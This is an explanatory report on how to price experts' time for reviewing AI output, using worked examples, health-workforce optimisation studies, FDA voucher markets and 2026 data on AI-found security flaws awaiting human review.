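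The figure comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a blog post about a test on 1.8 million lines of code. Contrast started with an engineer who costs $150,000 a year including overheads, or about $72 an hour. At half an hour, or $36, per finding, 3,560 findings take 1,780 hours and cost $128,160. Since a finding changes nothing until an engineer accepts it, this is close to the wage cost of an approval gate.

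Contrast Security sells tools that protect applications while they run, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and its post ends by recommending "runtime visibility". On a sales page, it applies the same 30 minutes to a company with 50 code repositories to get $6.4 million. At $72 an hour, that would pay about 43 security engineers for a year, but a company hiring that many at once would probably have to pay well over $72 an hour. Jäger and colleagues found that each additional hire costs a firm more when it is already hiring quickly.

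Stenberg's slide leaves out the original post's caveat that the sum assumes every finding is worth reviewing, when many are not. The scan rated 1,000 findings as high-severity, and reviewing only those would take 500 hours and cost $36,000. But the ratings were unreliable, and Contrast describes two supposedly critical findings that turned out to be harmless.

Thirty minutes may also be wrong. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. At four hours each, the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $288,000. But the reports that reach curl are often polished and technically correct, while an engineer may be able to dismiss much of a scanner's noise in a few minutes. So even if the $72 hourly rate is right, plausible review times give totals from $36,000 to $288,000.

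The cost of review time also depends on what the engineers would otherwise be doing and how soon the company needs the results. At half an hour per finding and $100 an hour, reviewing all 3,560 findings would cost $178,000 in the example team's wages. If the team dropped everything else, it would finish in about eleven weeks and forgo $561,000 of other work. If it spent 20 hours a week on the findings, it would displace only type C reviews, at a cost of $214,000, but would take 89 weeks, which is a long time to leave a security hole open. A team with enough idle hours could review the findings without forgoing any other work.

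It also matters whether something cheaper could do part of the job. Elastic, a software company, built an AI system that assesses reports to its bug-bounty programme for about $2 each. It agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. Contrast had less success with a panel of three AI models, which marked 57% of findings as needing further analysis. Engineers who checked the panel's results found that half of the remaining findings were false alarms. Where a rule requires a qualified person to approve each output, even a very good AI assessor can only shorten that person's work.

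The value placed on an engineer's hour can change which scanner a company should buy. Contrast also tried a more careful scanner that used several AI agents. It estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in computing, or $65,000 to $150,000 including engineers' review at $72 an hour. That is about the same as the cheap scan, whose results take $128,000 of engineers' time to read. If each hour were worth $250, the cheap scan would cost about $445,000 and the careful one $120,000 to $256,000. If the engineers would otherwise be idle, the cheap scan would cost only $315, compared with at least $43,000 for the careful one.

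### A rule for choosing

The price of an hour of expert review is the lower of two figures. One is the value of the work that the present staff give up to provide the hour. The other is the full cost of getting another qualified hour soon enough to replace it, including recruitment, training and any raises for existing staff. The lower figure applies because a company has to give up the work only when it can't replace the hour for less than the work is worth.

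When the work that experts give up to do reviews is worth less than their wage, the price of review time stays at that lower value until the company can reduce its staff, and then rises to the wage.

For a team with more work than hours, this gives:

| Time covered by the decision | Experts are easy to hire | Experts are hard to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Too short to hire anyone | Value of forgone work, or a contractor's rate if lower | Value of forgone work |
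| Long enough to hire, but not to train a new expert | Wage cost plus recruitment | Value of forgone work, or the cost of luring someone from another employer if lower |
| Long enough to train new experts | Close to the wage cost | Wage cost plus training and any raises for existing staff |

Whether a shortage counts as short depends on how soon the decision must be made. Dakin and Tsiachristas observe that pandemic shortages of ventilators, tests and staff each lasted only months, but that governments often had to decide faster than that. Similarly, a team that has to ship a release on Friday must treat a reviewer shortage as permanent, even if it will end in March.

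At twice its starting volume, the example team gives up work worth $250 for each expert hour it loses. If a qualified contractor can start on Monday at $115 an hour and work as many hours as the team wants, the price of an hour is $115. If nobody outside the company knows the system well enough to approve a change, the price is $250 until new experts have learned the system.

The exact price of review time often doesn't matter. A gate that prevents $500 of losses for every hour of review is worth having at either $100 or $250 an hour, and one that prevents $50 is not worth having at either price. The value of forgone work needs careful measurement only when the benefit falls between the two prices.

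## Estimating the value of forgone work from evidence

The example team's price of $120 an hour came from a table that gave the value of every job. Few companies have such a table, so most need another way to estimate what their experts' time is worth. They can model all the uses that compete for it, keep records of the work that experts postpone or drop, look at what people pay for scarce expert review, or work out what it would cost to add more experts. Much of the evidence comes from health care, where staff shortages are common and researchers can estimate what patients lose.

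### Modelling every competing use

A full model is a larger version of the example team's linear programme. Its inputs are each use's value, required expert time and demand, along with the supply of each kind of expert.

Mohan, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting the revision of the health benefits package in Uganda*, built a model like this for a national health service. They started with 278 treatments and preventive measures and found enough data for 128. The model calculated how many patients should receive each one. Its main limits were a budget for drugs and other supplies, and the working time of five staff groups: doctors, nurses, pharmacists, nutrition officers and mental health officers.

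Mohan and colleagues aimed to save as many years of healthy life as possible. They took each treatment's benefit and subtracted the health that its cost could have bought elsewhere, at $161 per healthy year. The results are therefore net gains, and any value the model gives to staff time is in addition to its ordinary cost.

When each job was reserved for its own staff group, the best plan included 58 treatments and saved 49.9 million healthy years. It used all of the pharmacists' and nutrition officers' time, but only 78% of the doctors' and 44% of the nurses'. There weren't enough pharmacists to dispense drugs to more patients.

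Mohan and colleagues then calculated what an extra $1,000 of government spending on each resource would achieve. They repeated the calculation, this time letting nurses take over the tasks of pharmacists and nutrition officers who had run out of time.

| Use of an extra $1,000 | Healthy years saved, fixed roles | Healthy years saved, nurses may take over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition officers | 3,122 | 25.7 |
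| Pharmacists | 1,226 | 17.8 |
| Nurses | 0 | 18.1 |
| Doctors | 0 | 8.2 |
| Mental health officers | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs and other supplies | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If roles are fixed, hiring more doctors or nurses achieves nothing, because their patients would still wait for a pharmacist. Once nurses can dispense drugs, the plan can include ten more treatments, the total gain rises by 7.8%, and doctors and nurses have no time to spare. The return on nurses' time rises from zero to 18 healthy years per $1,000, while the return on pharmacists' time falls by a factor of almost 70.

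Salaries are the same in both versions, but a rule about who may do which job changed the shadow price of everyone's time except the mental health officers'. Pricing that time at the wage would miss this change. The two versions also differ in how much the choice of staff group matters. When a nurse can replace a pharmacist, an hour of either is presumably worth about the same, so the remaining differences in return mostly reflect pay.

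A company that lets only senior engineers approve changes resembles a health service that lets only pharmacists dispense drugs. If the example company let experienced mid-level engineers approve cosmetic changes (type C), the five experts would have 140 hours of work for their 160 available hours, and the price of their time would fall from $120 to zero. Mohan and colleagues warn that sharing tasks this way requires training and supervision, which their model leaves out.

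The very large numbers in the fixed-roles column need careful interpretation. At $161 per healthy year, $1,000 of pharmacists' time would be worth almost $200,000 more than it costs. That can only be true of the next few pharmacists, because the price would fall as soon as something else became the bottleneck. The model also assumes that the government can buy any amount of staff time and immediately put it to work in the right place.

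Missing data can also distort the price. Mohan and colleagues had no Ugandan figures for how long each treatment takes, so they used figures from Malawi, and they had to leave out 150 treatments. Leaving out valuable uses tends to make the estimated price of expert time too low. If the example company listed only its reviews and forgot the experts' own work, it would count 120 hours of work for 160 available expert hours and price their time at zero.

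### Why the scarcest experts shouldn't get all the money

A price calculated for one organisation may be badly wrong for another. *Using economic analysis to inform health resource allocation* (Rao, Nkhoma and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar linear programme for Malawi, covering 141 treatments. The bottleneck there was doctors and clinical officers, and another $1,000 spent on them would save more than 275 healthy years. In Uganda's fixed-roles model, the same money spent on doctors would save none.

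The value of one more hour can also be very different from the value of ending a shortage. In Malawi, removing all staff limits would raise the total from 51.7 million healthy years to 55.1 million, a gain of less than 7%, because the drug budget would then limit the plan.

In *Health impacts of expanding the health workforce across cadres*, She, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated Malawi's public health service from 2025 to 2034 to test whether new money is best spent on the experts with the highest shadow price. The simulated staff budget grew by 4.2% a year, and they compared 33 ways of dividing the increase among five staff groups.

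Spending all the money on one staff group did worse than expanding every group at the same rate. The population lost 3.3% more healthy years when the money went to clinical staff such as doctors, 4.4% more when it went to pharmacy staff, and 5.5% more when it went to nurses and midwives. The best of the 33 ways of dividing the money gave 43% to clinical staff, 37% to nurses and midwives, 14% to pharmacy staff and 6% to everyone else. With that division, the population lost 3.9% fewer healthy years than with uniform expansion, a difference of 3.4 million.

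Pharmacy staff account for only about 3% of Malawi's health salaries, so giving them the whole increase would expand their numbers by 35% a year. Long before 2034, pharmacists would be waiting for doctors to write prescriptions. The example team's seventh expert would also have run short of work.

She and her colleagues held salaries fixed, left out recruitment and training costs, and assumed that staff groups can't share tasks. The Ugandan study suggests that this last assumption can matter more than anything else in the model.

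### A shortcut from two options already in use

Van Baal and colleagues' method requires data on only two uses, provided the organisation already has the right mix of both. In their surgical-robot example, a traditional operation costs $10,000, of which $8,000 is for staff, and a robot operation costs $20,000, of which $5,000 is for staff. Both benefit the patient equally.

Replacing one robot operation with a traditional one frees $10,000 of the total budget but uses $3,000 more of the limited staff spending. If the mix is already the best possible, this swap neither gains nor loses anything. Raising the staff limit by $3,000 must therefore be worth as much as adding $10,000 to the total budget. In symbols,

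λₓ / λ = (s − t) / (q − p) = (20 − 10) / (8 − 5) = 10/3

where λₓ is the value of raising the staff limit by a dollar, λ is the value of adding a dollar to the total budget, s and t are the total costs of the robot and traditional operations in thousands of dollars, and p and q are the staff costs included in them.

Van Baal and colleagues checked the ratio by raising each limit by $100,000 in turn. Raising the staff limit added 9.1 QALYs, and raising the total budget added 2.7. The ratio follows the premium convention, so adding the dollar's ordinary cost gives the full weight of 4.33.

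A software company could use the same method. Suppose it can't get more reviewers for now, and makes similar changes with two AI tools. The cheaper tool costs $20 per change, and each change takes an expert an hour to review. The other costs $95 but tests its own work, so a review takes half an hour. With reviewers at $100 an hour, a change costs $120 in total with the first tool and $145 with the second. The second tool adds $25 to the total but saves $50 of review, so the formula gives 25/50, or 0.5. Each dollar of reviewers' pay therefore has a weight of 1.5, and an hour of review is worth $150. Dividing the extra $75 the company pays for the second tool by the half hour it saves gives the same answer.

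The formula is very sensitive to small errors when the two options use similar amounts of scarce labour per QALY. Van Baal and colleagues also applied it to the Zambian eye clinics, using rough estimates of $20 in labour for each cataract operation and $10 for each correction of a refractive error such as short sight. Labour per QALY came to $55.6 for the operation and $52.6 for the correction. Dividing by that small difference gave a ratio of 89.7, and so a weight of about 91. If the labour for a correction had cost $9, the weight would have been 33. At $11, the ratio would have been negative, which makes no sense as a price.

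The method also depends on the existing mix being a good one. *Informing Balanced Investment in Services and Health Systems* objects that health planners in poorer countries often don't have good enough cost data for their choices to reveal what a resource is worth. If a software company chose its AI tools because of a discount, its choices don't reveal this either. Dakin and Tsiachristas point out that the weights change whenever a health service adopts another large programme, so they need regular updating.

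### Records of postponed and dropped work

A company can also ask its experts to record each job that a review displaces, the hours it needs and what it is worth. The price of review time is the value per hour of the best job that never gets done. For the example team, that job would be one of the leftover cosmetic changes, which gives the same $120 an hour without a linear programme.

She and colleagues' study offers some support for this approach. To find the best of their 33 ways of dividing the money, they ran the simulation with no new staff, counted the services that patients went without because staff were unavailable, and worked out how much time each staff group would have needed to provide them. They divided the money in proportion to the cost of that time. This did about as well as a more elaborate method that fitted an equation to the results of all the simulations and searched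 for the best division. But a company's records will have gaps, unlike a simulation's, which include every service that patients miss.

The size of a backlog is a poor guide to the value of expert time. In the Zambian study, 77 patients had cataract surgery and almost 100 others who needed it did not. At 0.36 QALYs per operation, the untreated patients lost roughly 35 QALYs. But van Baal and colleagues estimated that removing the labour limit would have gained fewer than 6, because the clinics' budget would have run out after 114 operations, leaving nothing for correcting refractive errors. An approval queue can also overstate the value of expert time, as it did when the example company had a limit on releases.

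Postponing work costs less than dropping it. Suppose a new feature would earn $500 a week for two years, or about $52,000 in total. If a review delays it by a week, the company loses $500. In a team that is always busy, however, the delayed feature pushes back another job, which pushes back another, until eventually one is dropped. The cost of the review then includes the dropped job's value, so the company has to track jobs for months to estimate it.

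Work that nobody proposes is the hardest to record. If a cryptographer has a two-month queue, other engineers will learn to avoid changes that need the cryptographer's approval. The queue may then stay short while the shortage gets worse. Old requests that nobody wants any more cause the opposite error by making the backlog look more valuable than it is.

### What drug companies pay for a faster review

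Market prices have the advantage that somebody was willing to pay them. A contractor's rate is the simplest example, if the contractor is qualified to approve the same outputs by the same deadline. Even that rate may vary between buyers, and *What are economic costs and when should they be used* notes that such variation can make a resource's opportunity cost hard to value.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may award a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for certain drugs, including treatments for rare childhood diseases and tropical diseases. The company can sell the voucher or use it to speed up the review of another drug. Egetis Therapeutics, which received a voucher in September 2026, agreed to sell it for $190 million. RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* describes a similar sale.

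Anyone who uses a voucher must also pay the FDA a fee. According to Lachman Consultants' *fee rate announced for using a priority review voucher* (2025), the fee was $2,482,446 in fiscal year 2025 and $519,974 less in fiscal year 2026. The 2026 fee, about $1.96 million, is roughly a hundredth of what a voucher sells for. The FDA (2025) bases the fee on how much more an average priority review costs the agency than an ordinary one.

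The voucher's price mostly reflects the value of speed to the buyer, so it doesn't show that the FDA's reviewers are worth a hundred times what they cost. 이 (2026) points out in *우선심사 바우처*, a Korean explainer, that a voucher can shorten a review by up to four months but doesn't change the chance of approval. If a company expects a new drug to earn $50 million a month, selling it four months earlier could be worth $200 million, however many hours the reviewers spend on it.

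The price also depends on how many vouchers are for sale, and it leaves out any delay to other companies' drugs. To turn it into a shadow price, one would need to know how many extra expert hours a priority review takes and what the reviewers would otherwise have done with those hours.

The same confusion can arise inside a company. Suppose a product manager offers $500 from the department's budget to have a half-hour review done today instead of on Friday. The $500 measures what the manager would lose by waiting. It doesn't show that an expert's hour is worth $1,000, because the review takes half an hour on either day.

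The official fee isn't a shadow price either. Citeline's *US FDA’s New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike* attributes an 89% rise in the 2025 fee partly to a fall in the number of reviews. The average cost of a review often rises when there are fewer reviews to spread costs over, but the shadow price of reviewers' time would normally fall.

Some rights to faster review, such as the FDA's separate Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, have no market price because they can't be sold. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, notes that the agency has awarded no new ones since May 2026, although the US health department says the pilot is continuing.

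### The cost of adding experts

The cost of adding experts is often the easiest figure to find, because it comes from pay scales, course fees and recruiters' invoices. It can be much higher than the wage. *Empirical estimation of resource constraints for use in model-based economic evaluation* (Bozzani, Mudzengi and colleagues, 2018) estimated this cost for South Africa, which was considering tuberculosis screening for nearly everyone who visits a public clinic.

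The most thorough version had nurses ask each visitor about four symptoms. This needed 3.2 billion more minutes of nursing by 2035, under a mid-range assumption about how many nurses the tuberculosis programme could take from other services. Bozzani and colleagues assumed that the programme would first recruit nurses from private employers and then pay to train new ones. Training takes three or four years, during which the government pays each student $676 a month.

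The extra nurses would cost $3.76 billion, including $1.66 billion for salaries and $2.09 billion for training. That is about $70 for each extra hour of nursing. The later South African study, *Informing Balanced Investment in Services and Health Systems*, priced ordinary nursing time at 34 cents a minute, or about $20 an hour. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the newly trained nurses would keep working after 2035, when the calculation stops.

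The later study also estimated what the programme would lose without the extra nurses. The four-symptom screening would save 907,000 healthy years over two decades with no limits on staff, but only 27,000 even under the most generous assumption about existing nurses. Money was much less of a constraint, since the middle forecast of the tuberculosis budget would have covered the screening in full. Adding the nurses needed for the most ambitious plan, which combined this screening with better follow-up tests, would raise spending on tuberculosis services by about 60%, from $6.3 billion to $10 billion.

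The cost of adding an hour isn't evidence that the hour is worth buying. Once the later study included the cost of hiring and training nurses, the ambitious plan became much worse value for money. If an extra hour of nursing costs $70 but produces only $50 worth of health, the hour should be priced at $50. An analyst who used $70 would be assuming that the expansion was worthwhile.

In other cases, adding capacity is clearly a good idea. In Dakin and Tsiachristas's partly invented set of 23 treatments, the health service could spend £14.8 million on 29,874 more hours of operating-theatre time and produce 743,320 QALYs, 991 more than the best plan within the original limits. But they note that building theatres and training surgeons could take years, so the calculation is little help to a hospital that is short of theatre time now.

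A less thorough check can also reduce the need for experts. If South African nurses asked visitors only about a two-week cough, instead of four symptoms, the extra staff would cost $463 million rather than $3.76 billion. But with no limits on staff, the single question would save 255,000 healthy years, compared with 907,000 for all four. A company should decide how thorough each review needs to be before pricing more reviewers.

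### Reviewers of AI output

Contrast Security's $128,000 for reading a scanner's findings and the EU study's €7,764 for human oversight are both based on hours multiplied by pay. Neither figure includes the value of the work reviewers gave up, so neither estimates a shadow price. The health studies can't supply that value because their results depend on local rules and shortages. Van Baal and colleagues' two examples alone gave weights of 4.3 and 91.

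A company can still get a rough range from its own decisions. If it recently hired a contractor for $115 an hour and turned down an equally good one at $150, an hour of review is probably worth between $115 and $150. Dakin and Tsiachristas used similar reasoning when they inferred the value of operating theatre time from the patients whom local health bodies refused to refer. The range is unreliable if the decisions didn't reflect the value of the work. For example, a manager may have turned down the second contractor because the quarter's budget had run out, even though valuable changes were waiting. A month of records would help show whether that happened.

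## How the price changes as AI output outgrows the reviewers

A price inferred from this month's decisions goes out of date if AI tools produce more next month. The example team's table of values and review times shows how far the price can move. Suppose the number of items of each type grows by the same proportion, while the team keeps its 160 expert hours and 80 hours of its own work a week. The volume multiple is weekly AI output divided by its starting level of 240 items, so a multiple of 2 means 480 items a week.

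| Volume multiple | Price of an expert hour | Where one more hour would go | What the team has dropped entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | $0 | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 0.67 to 1.33 | $120 | Type C reviews | Nothing |
| 1.33 to 2.67 | $250 | The experts' own work | Type C reviews |
| 2.67 to 8 | $400 | Type B reviews | Type C reviews and own work |
| Above 8 | $600 | Type A reviews | Everything except type A reviews |

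The price is zero while the tools produce fewer than 160 items a week, because the experts can review everything and finish their own work. Beyond that, every extra repair or feature (types A and B) takes half an hour of review away from cosmetic changes (type C), so the price is the $120 an hour those changes bring in. At a multiple of 1.33, the team stops reviewing cosmetic changes. Further growth takes time from the experts' own work, and the price rises to $250 an hour. At 2.67, the five senior engineers spend all their time reviewing AI output. After that, repairs displace features, and the price is $400 an hour. Above 8, there are more repairs than the team can review, so each one it approves displaces another, and the price is $600 an hour.

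The price stops rising there only because the example gives every repair the same value. In reality some repairs are worth more than others, and a team with too many to review would choose the most valuable. If the least valuable repair it still had time to review was worth $1,000, the price would be $2,000 an hour.

The $100 wage is too high a price for review time when the multiple is below 0.67 and too low when it is above. At a multiple of 4, the right price is $400, four times the wage.

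The team's week is worth $50,400 at the starting volume, $66,000 at twice that volume, $80,000 at four times, and $96,000 at eight times or more. The total rises because the experts spend their hours on better and better items, so a rising price doesn't mean that the AI tools are doing harm.

The price of zero at the bottom of the table is less reliable than it looks, because work arrives unevenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team of reviewers as a queue with random arrivals. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's hours that the work takes up. That factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. The example team is 95% busy at a multiple of 0.6, where the table gives a price of zero. If volume alternates between multiples of 0.5 and 0.8, the average is below the first price step, but the price is still $120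 in the busy weeks unless the cosmetic changes can wait for a quiet one.

### Output that doubles every year

Suppose AI output doubles every year, and the company adds 10% to its expert hours each year.

| Year | Volume multiple | Hours of work | Hours available | Price of an expert hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 160 | $120 |
| 1 | 2 | 320 | 176 | $250 |
| 2 | 4 | 560 | 194 | $400 |
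| 3 | 8 | 1,040 | 213 | $400 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,000 | 234 | $600 |

The price doesn't change between years 2 and 3, although the tools produce twice as much, because in both years the next hour of review would go to a new feature. A manager who watched only the price might conclude that the shortage had stabilised, but the price jumps again a year later.

The extra hiring doesn't change the price in any of these years, which would be the same if the team stayed at 160 hours a week. In year 3, that team would be exactly on the edge of a step, where gaining an hour adds $400 and losing one costs $600. The new hours are still well worth buying, since the 74 added by year 4 bring in more than $44,000 a week. But to keep the price at $120 through year 4, the company would need 1,040 hours a week, or 33 experts instead of about seven.

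All of this depends on the three types growing together. If only cosmetic changes multiplied, the price would stay at $120, because the team would still spend its last 20 hours on them however many were waiting. Something like this may be happening in security work. Stenberg said in October that new findings in curl, the data-transfer program, tend to be less serious than older ones, though he expected reports to keep increasing.

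### When AI does the experts' own work

AI tools might also take over some of the experts' non-review work. Suppose a tool can do most of that work nearly as well as the experts, which cuts its value from $250 to $50 an hour. At a multiple of 2, the team would then review cosmetic changes before doing its own work, and the price would fall from $250 to $120. At the starting volume, the price would fall from $120 to $50, which is half the wage.

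At a multiple of 4, though, the price would stay at $400. The experts gave up their own work long before that point, so its value no longer affects the price. Automating that work helps only when the shortage of reviewers is mild.

AI could also raise the price by making experts more productive. If better tools raised the value of their own work to $500 an hour, that work would take priority over new features. At a multiple of 2, the price would then rise from $250 to $400.

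### Faster reviews

Suppose new tools cut every review from 30 minutes to 15, perhaps by running the tests and pointing the expert to the risky lines. The expert can then approve four items an hour instead of two.

| Volume multiple | Price per hour, 30-minute reviews | Price per hour, 15-minute reviews | Cost per item, before | Cost per item, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $0 | $60 | $0 |
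| 2 | $250 | $240 | $125 | $60 |
| 4 | $400 | $250 | $200 | $62.50 |
| 10 | $600 | $800 | $300 | $200 |
| 20 | $600 | $1,200 | $300 | $300 |

When AI output is low, the new tools let the experts catch up with their work, and their time gets cheaper. When output is 10 times as high, the tools make an hour of their time more expensive. Without the tools, an expert could use one more hour to approve two repairs worth $300 each, for a total of $600. With them, the team can already review every repair, so an expert would use the extra hour to approve four features worth $200 each, for a total of $800. Each review still costs less, $200 instead of $300, because it takes a quarter of an hour instead of half an hour.

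At a multiple of 10, the tools make each additional hour of review worth $200 more, so a company would be wrong to hire fewer reviewers just because reviews are quicker. The higher hourly price does not mean that the tools have made its shortage worse.

At a multiple of 20, the team again has more repairs than it can review, even at 15 minutes each. The cost per item returns to $300, but the team approves twice as many repairs as it would without the tools.

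Faster reviews may also let more errors through. Bartolucci and Vivo count the experts' time on an AI-assisted task as

r + p × R

where r is the time spent on review, p is the chance that an error gets past it and comes back as extra work, and R is the average time needed to put that error right. Suppose R is five hours. If 15-minute reviews miss errors in five more changes out of every hundred, the repairs add an average of 15 minutes per change, and the whole saving disappears.

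Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if review and rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand, and enough of the tasks go through AI. The speed of the AI's first draft doesn't determine the outcome on its own.

Their model also gives a reason to expect p to rise just when experts are busiest. When other work is waiting, each extra minute on a draft costs more, so a sensible reviewer checks fewer low-risk drafts and spends less time on the rest. Under a strict approval gate, reviewers can't skip a draft, but they can still approve one after a glance. If they do, the team's recorded review times will fall and its AI tools will seem to be improving.

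### Outside reviewers, new hires and trainees

Outside reviewers can cap the price. If they will work any number of hours at $150 an hour, the price at a multiple of 4 falls from $400 to $150. The company should buy 160 hours a week from them, enough to review all the features and restore the experts' own work. It should still leave the cosmetic changes unreviewed, because they bring in only $120 per hour of review.

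If contractors can offer only 40 hours a week, the price stays at $400 because features are still waiting when those hours run out. The company gains $250 on each hour it buys, or $10,000 a week. A contractor's rate caps the price only if contractors can fill the whole gap, which grows with AI output. In year 4 of the doubling example, the company would need about 25 full-time contractors to bring the price down to $150, and other companies with the same tools would probably be trying to hire the same people.

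New hires have to learn the system before they can approve anything, and output keeps growing while they do, so a company that hires for its current queue will have too few experts by the time they qualify. At a multiple of 2, two more experts would lower the price from $250 to $120 if they could start immediately. If they take six months to qualify and AI output doubles every year, the multiple will be about 2.8 by then and the price will be $250 again. Hiring them is still a good decision, because the price would be $400 without them.

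Training someone already on the staff takes expert time, so it costs more as the shortage worsens. If preparing a junior engineer to approve changes takes 100 expert hours, the training costs $12,000 at the starting volume and $40,000 at a multiple of 4. The benefit grows faster than the cost. A new reviewer who works 32 hours a week provides review time worth $640 a week more than the wage at the starting volume, and $9,600 more at a multiple of 4. Leaving aside the trainee's pay while learning, the training pays for itself in 19 weeks at the starting volume and in just over four weeks at a multiple of 4.

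But a team at a multiple of 4 has to leave 200 features unapproved to free up those 100 hours, and a manager with a Friday deadline may keep putting that off.

### Where future reviewers come from

Training also requires junior staff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI removes the routine work through which people become experts. A junior engineer who spends three years fixing small faults learns what a dangerous change looks like. If AI tools fix those faults, the company saves money now but has nobody to promote later. The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop, and adds that experts weaken their own position when they write down what they know and companies train AI systems on it.

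Suppose two of the example team's five experts retire and nobody can replace them. At a multiple of 2, the remaining 96 hours aren't even enough to review all the features, and the price rises from $250 to $400.

However, retirement is slow compared with the growth in output that Catalini and colleagues have in mind. If the team lost 10% of its hours every year instead of gaining 10%, while output doubled, the price would reach $600 in year 3 instead of year 4. The volume of AI output matters much more than the supply of juniors over a few years, though that could reverse over a few decades, especially if output levels off.

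The Missing Junior Loop is part of a broader theory in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. Catalini and colleagues point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short code, which a user can check in seconds. As AI systems take on longer and riskier tasks, human checking becomes the binding constraint on growth and limits the value an economy can get from AI.

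The example team has such a ceiling, at $96,000 a week, but 15-minute reviews would raise it to $192,000. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing heavily in ways to check AI output. They warn against relying on one AI system to check another, because both may have the same blind spots.

Their formula for the cost of verification values checking at the expert's wage, so scarcity affects the cost only through pay. By this formula, the example team's half-hour review costs $50 at any volume, and a cosmetic change worth $60 always looks worth checking. At the shadow price, the same review costs $125 at a multiple of 2 and $300 above 8, and the team should stop checking cosmetic changes once the multiple reaches 1.33.

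The main warning in Catalini and colleagues' paper is about a "Runaway Risk Zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, where companies have a private incentive to release unchecked output. If pay lags behind the value of experts' time, a formula based on pay makes that zone look smaller than it is. When experts' time is worth four times their wage, all the cosmetic changes belong in the zone, but a formula based on the wage includes none of them.

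### Who gains from the scarcity

The two ways of pricing a review would give the same price if pay rose as fast as the shadow price. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models an economy in which this happens. AI systems attempt problems first and refer the ones they can't solve to people. Because computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, organisations compete for people and will pay little extra for another machine. The gains from combining the two therefore go to people as wages.

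At a multiple of 4, the example team's week is worth $80,000. If the experts earned the shadow price of $400 an hour, they would receive $64,000 of that. Above a multiple of 8, the week is worth $96,000 and they would receive all of it. If their wage cost stays at $100 an hour, the company pays $16,000 a week for them and keeps the rest. The German evidence on workers' deaths suggests that real employers pay something between the wage and the shadow price.

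Ide and Talamàs also show that better AI can make human time more valuable even when people have fewer problems left to solve. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 problems, solves 60 and refers the other 40 to an engineer, who spends an hour on each and solves 10. If the system improves and solves 20 of the 30 problems the engineer could not, the engineer receives only 20 problems but still solves 10 of them, which is twice as many per hour as before.

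The opposite happens if the system learns to solve problems the engineer could already solve. If it takes over five of those 10 problems and no others, the engineer can solve five of the remaining 35, or one in seven. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether people and AI can combine partial solutions. Ide and Talamàs find that if partial solutions can be combined perfectly, improving the AI where it is weak always lowers wages.

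In this model the AI system detects its own failures, so the engineer never sees the 60 problems it solved. Companies use approval gates because AI systems often miss their failures. With a gate, the engineer has to check all 100 results, and the number of checks doesn't fall as the system improves. A company with a gate therefore gets less of the benefit that Ide and Talamàs describe, unless better drafts take less time to check.

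### What happened to security reviewers in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI output is outgrowing human reviewers comes from software security. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results on 22 May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects, including 6,202 that it rated high or critical. Security experts had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and found 1,587 to be real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

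The latest counts, which Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, cover flaws of every severity and include findings by other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

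Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review. Nobody outside the company has looked at the remaining findings, which number roughly 28,000. Anthropic says human review limits how many findings it can report.

The gap between findings and fixes has widened since the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at the counts for the security company VulnCheck in September, when there were 26,153 findings and, by Anthropic's count, 421 fixes. By 2 November there were 11,813 more findings and 208 more fixes, or about 57 new findings for each new fix.

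The counts have problems. Garrity found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, less than half the number on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. The share of findings confirmed as real also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

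Even with perfect counts, it would be hard to tell which experts are scarce. Security firms have a queue of about 28,000 findings, but maintainers have more than 4,000 reports with no known fix. If maintainers are the scarcer experts, another hour of a security firm's time mostly moves a finding from the firm's queue to theirs. That hour would still have value if it turned up a critical flaw that maintainers should fix first.

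The load is easier to see at Microsoft, which handles its reports from arrival to repair. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) relays figures from a conference talk about the company's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, 24% of them contained nothing to fix, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem didn't exist. If every empty report takes an hour, they use 2,400 hours a month, the full working time of about 15 engineers. The share of empty reports had fallen from a peak of 42%, but the load still rose because so many more reports were coming in.

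### curl's maintainers

A small team shows more clearly what reviews displace. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days on these reports, and they took priority over everything else in the project. Like the example team, curl seemed to have reached the steps where reviews push out the experts' own work.

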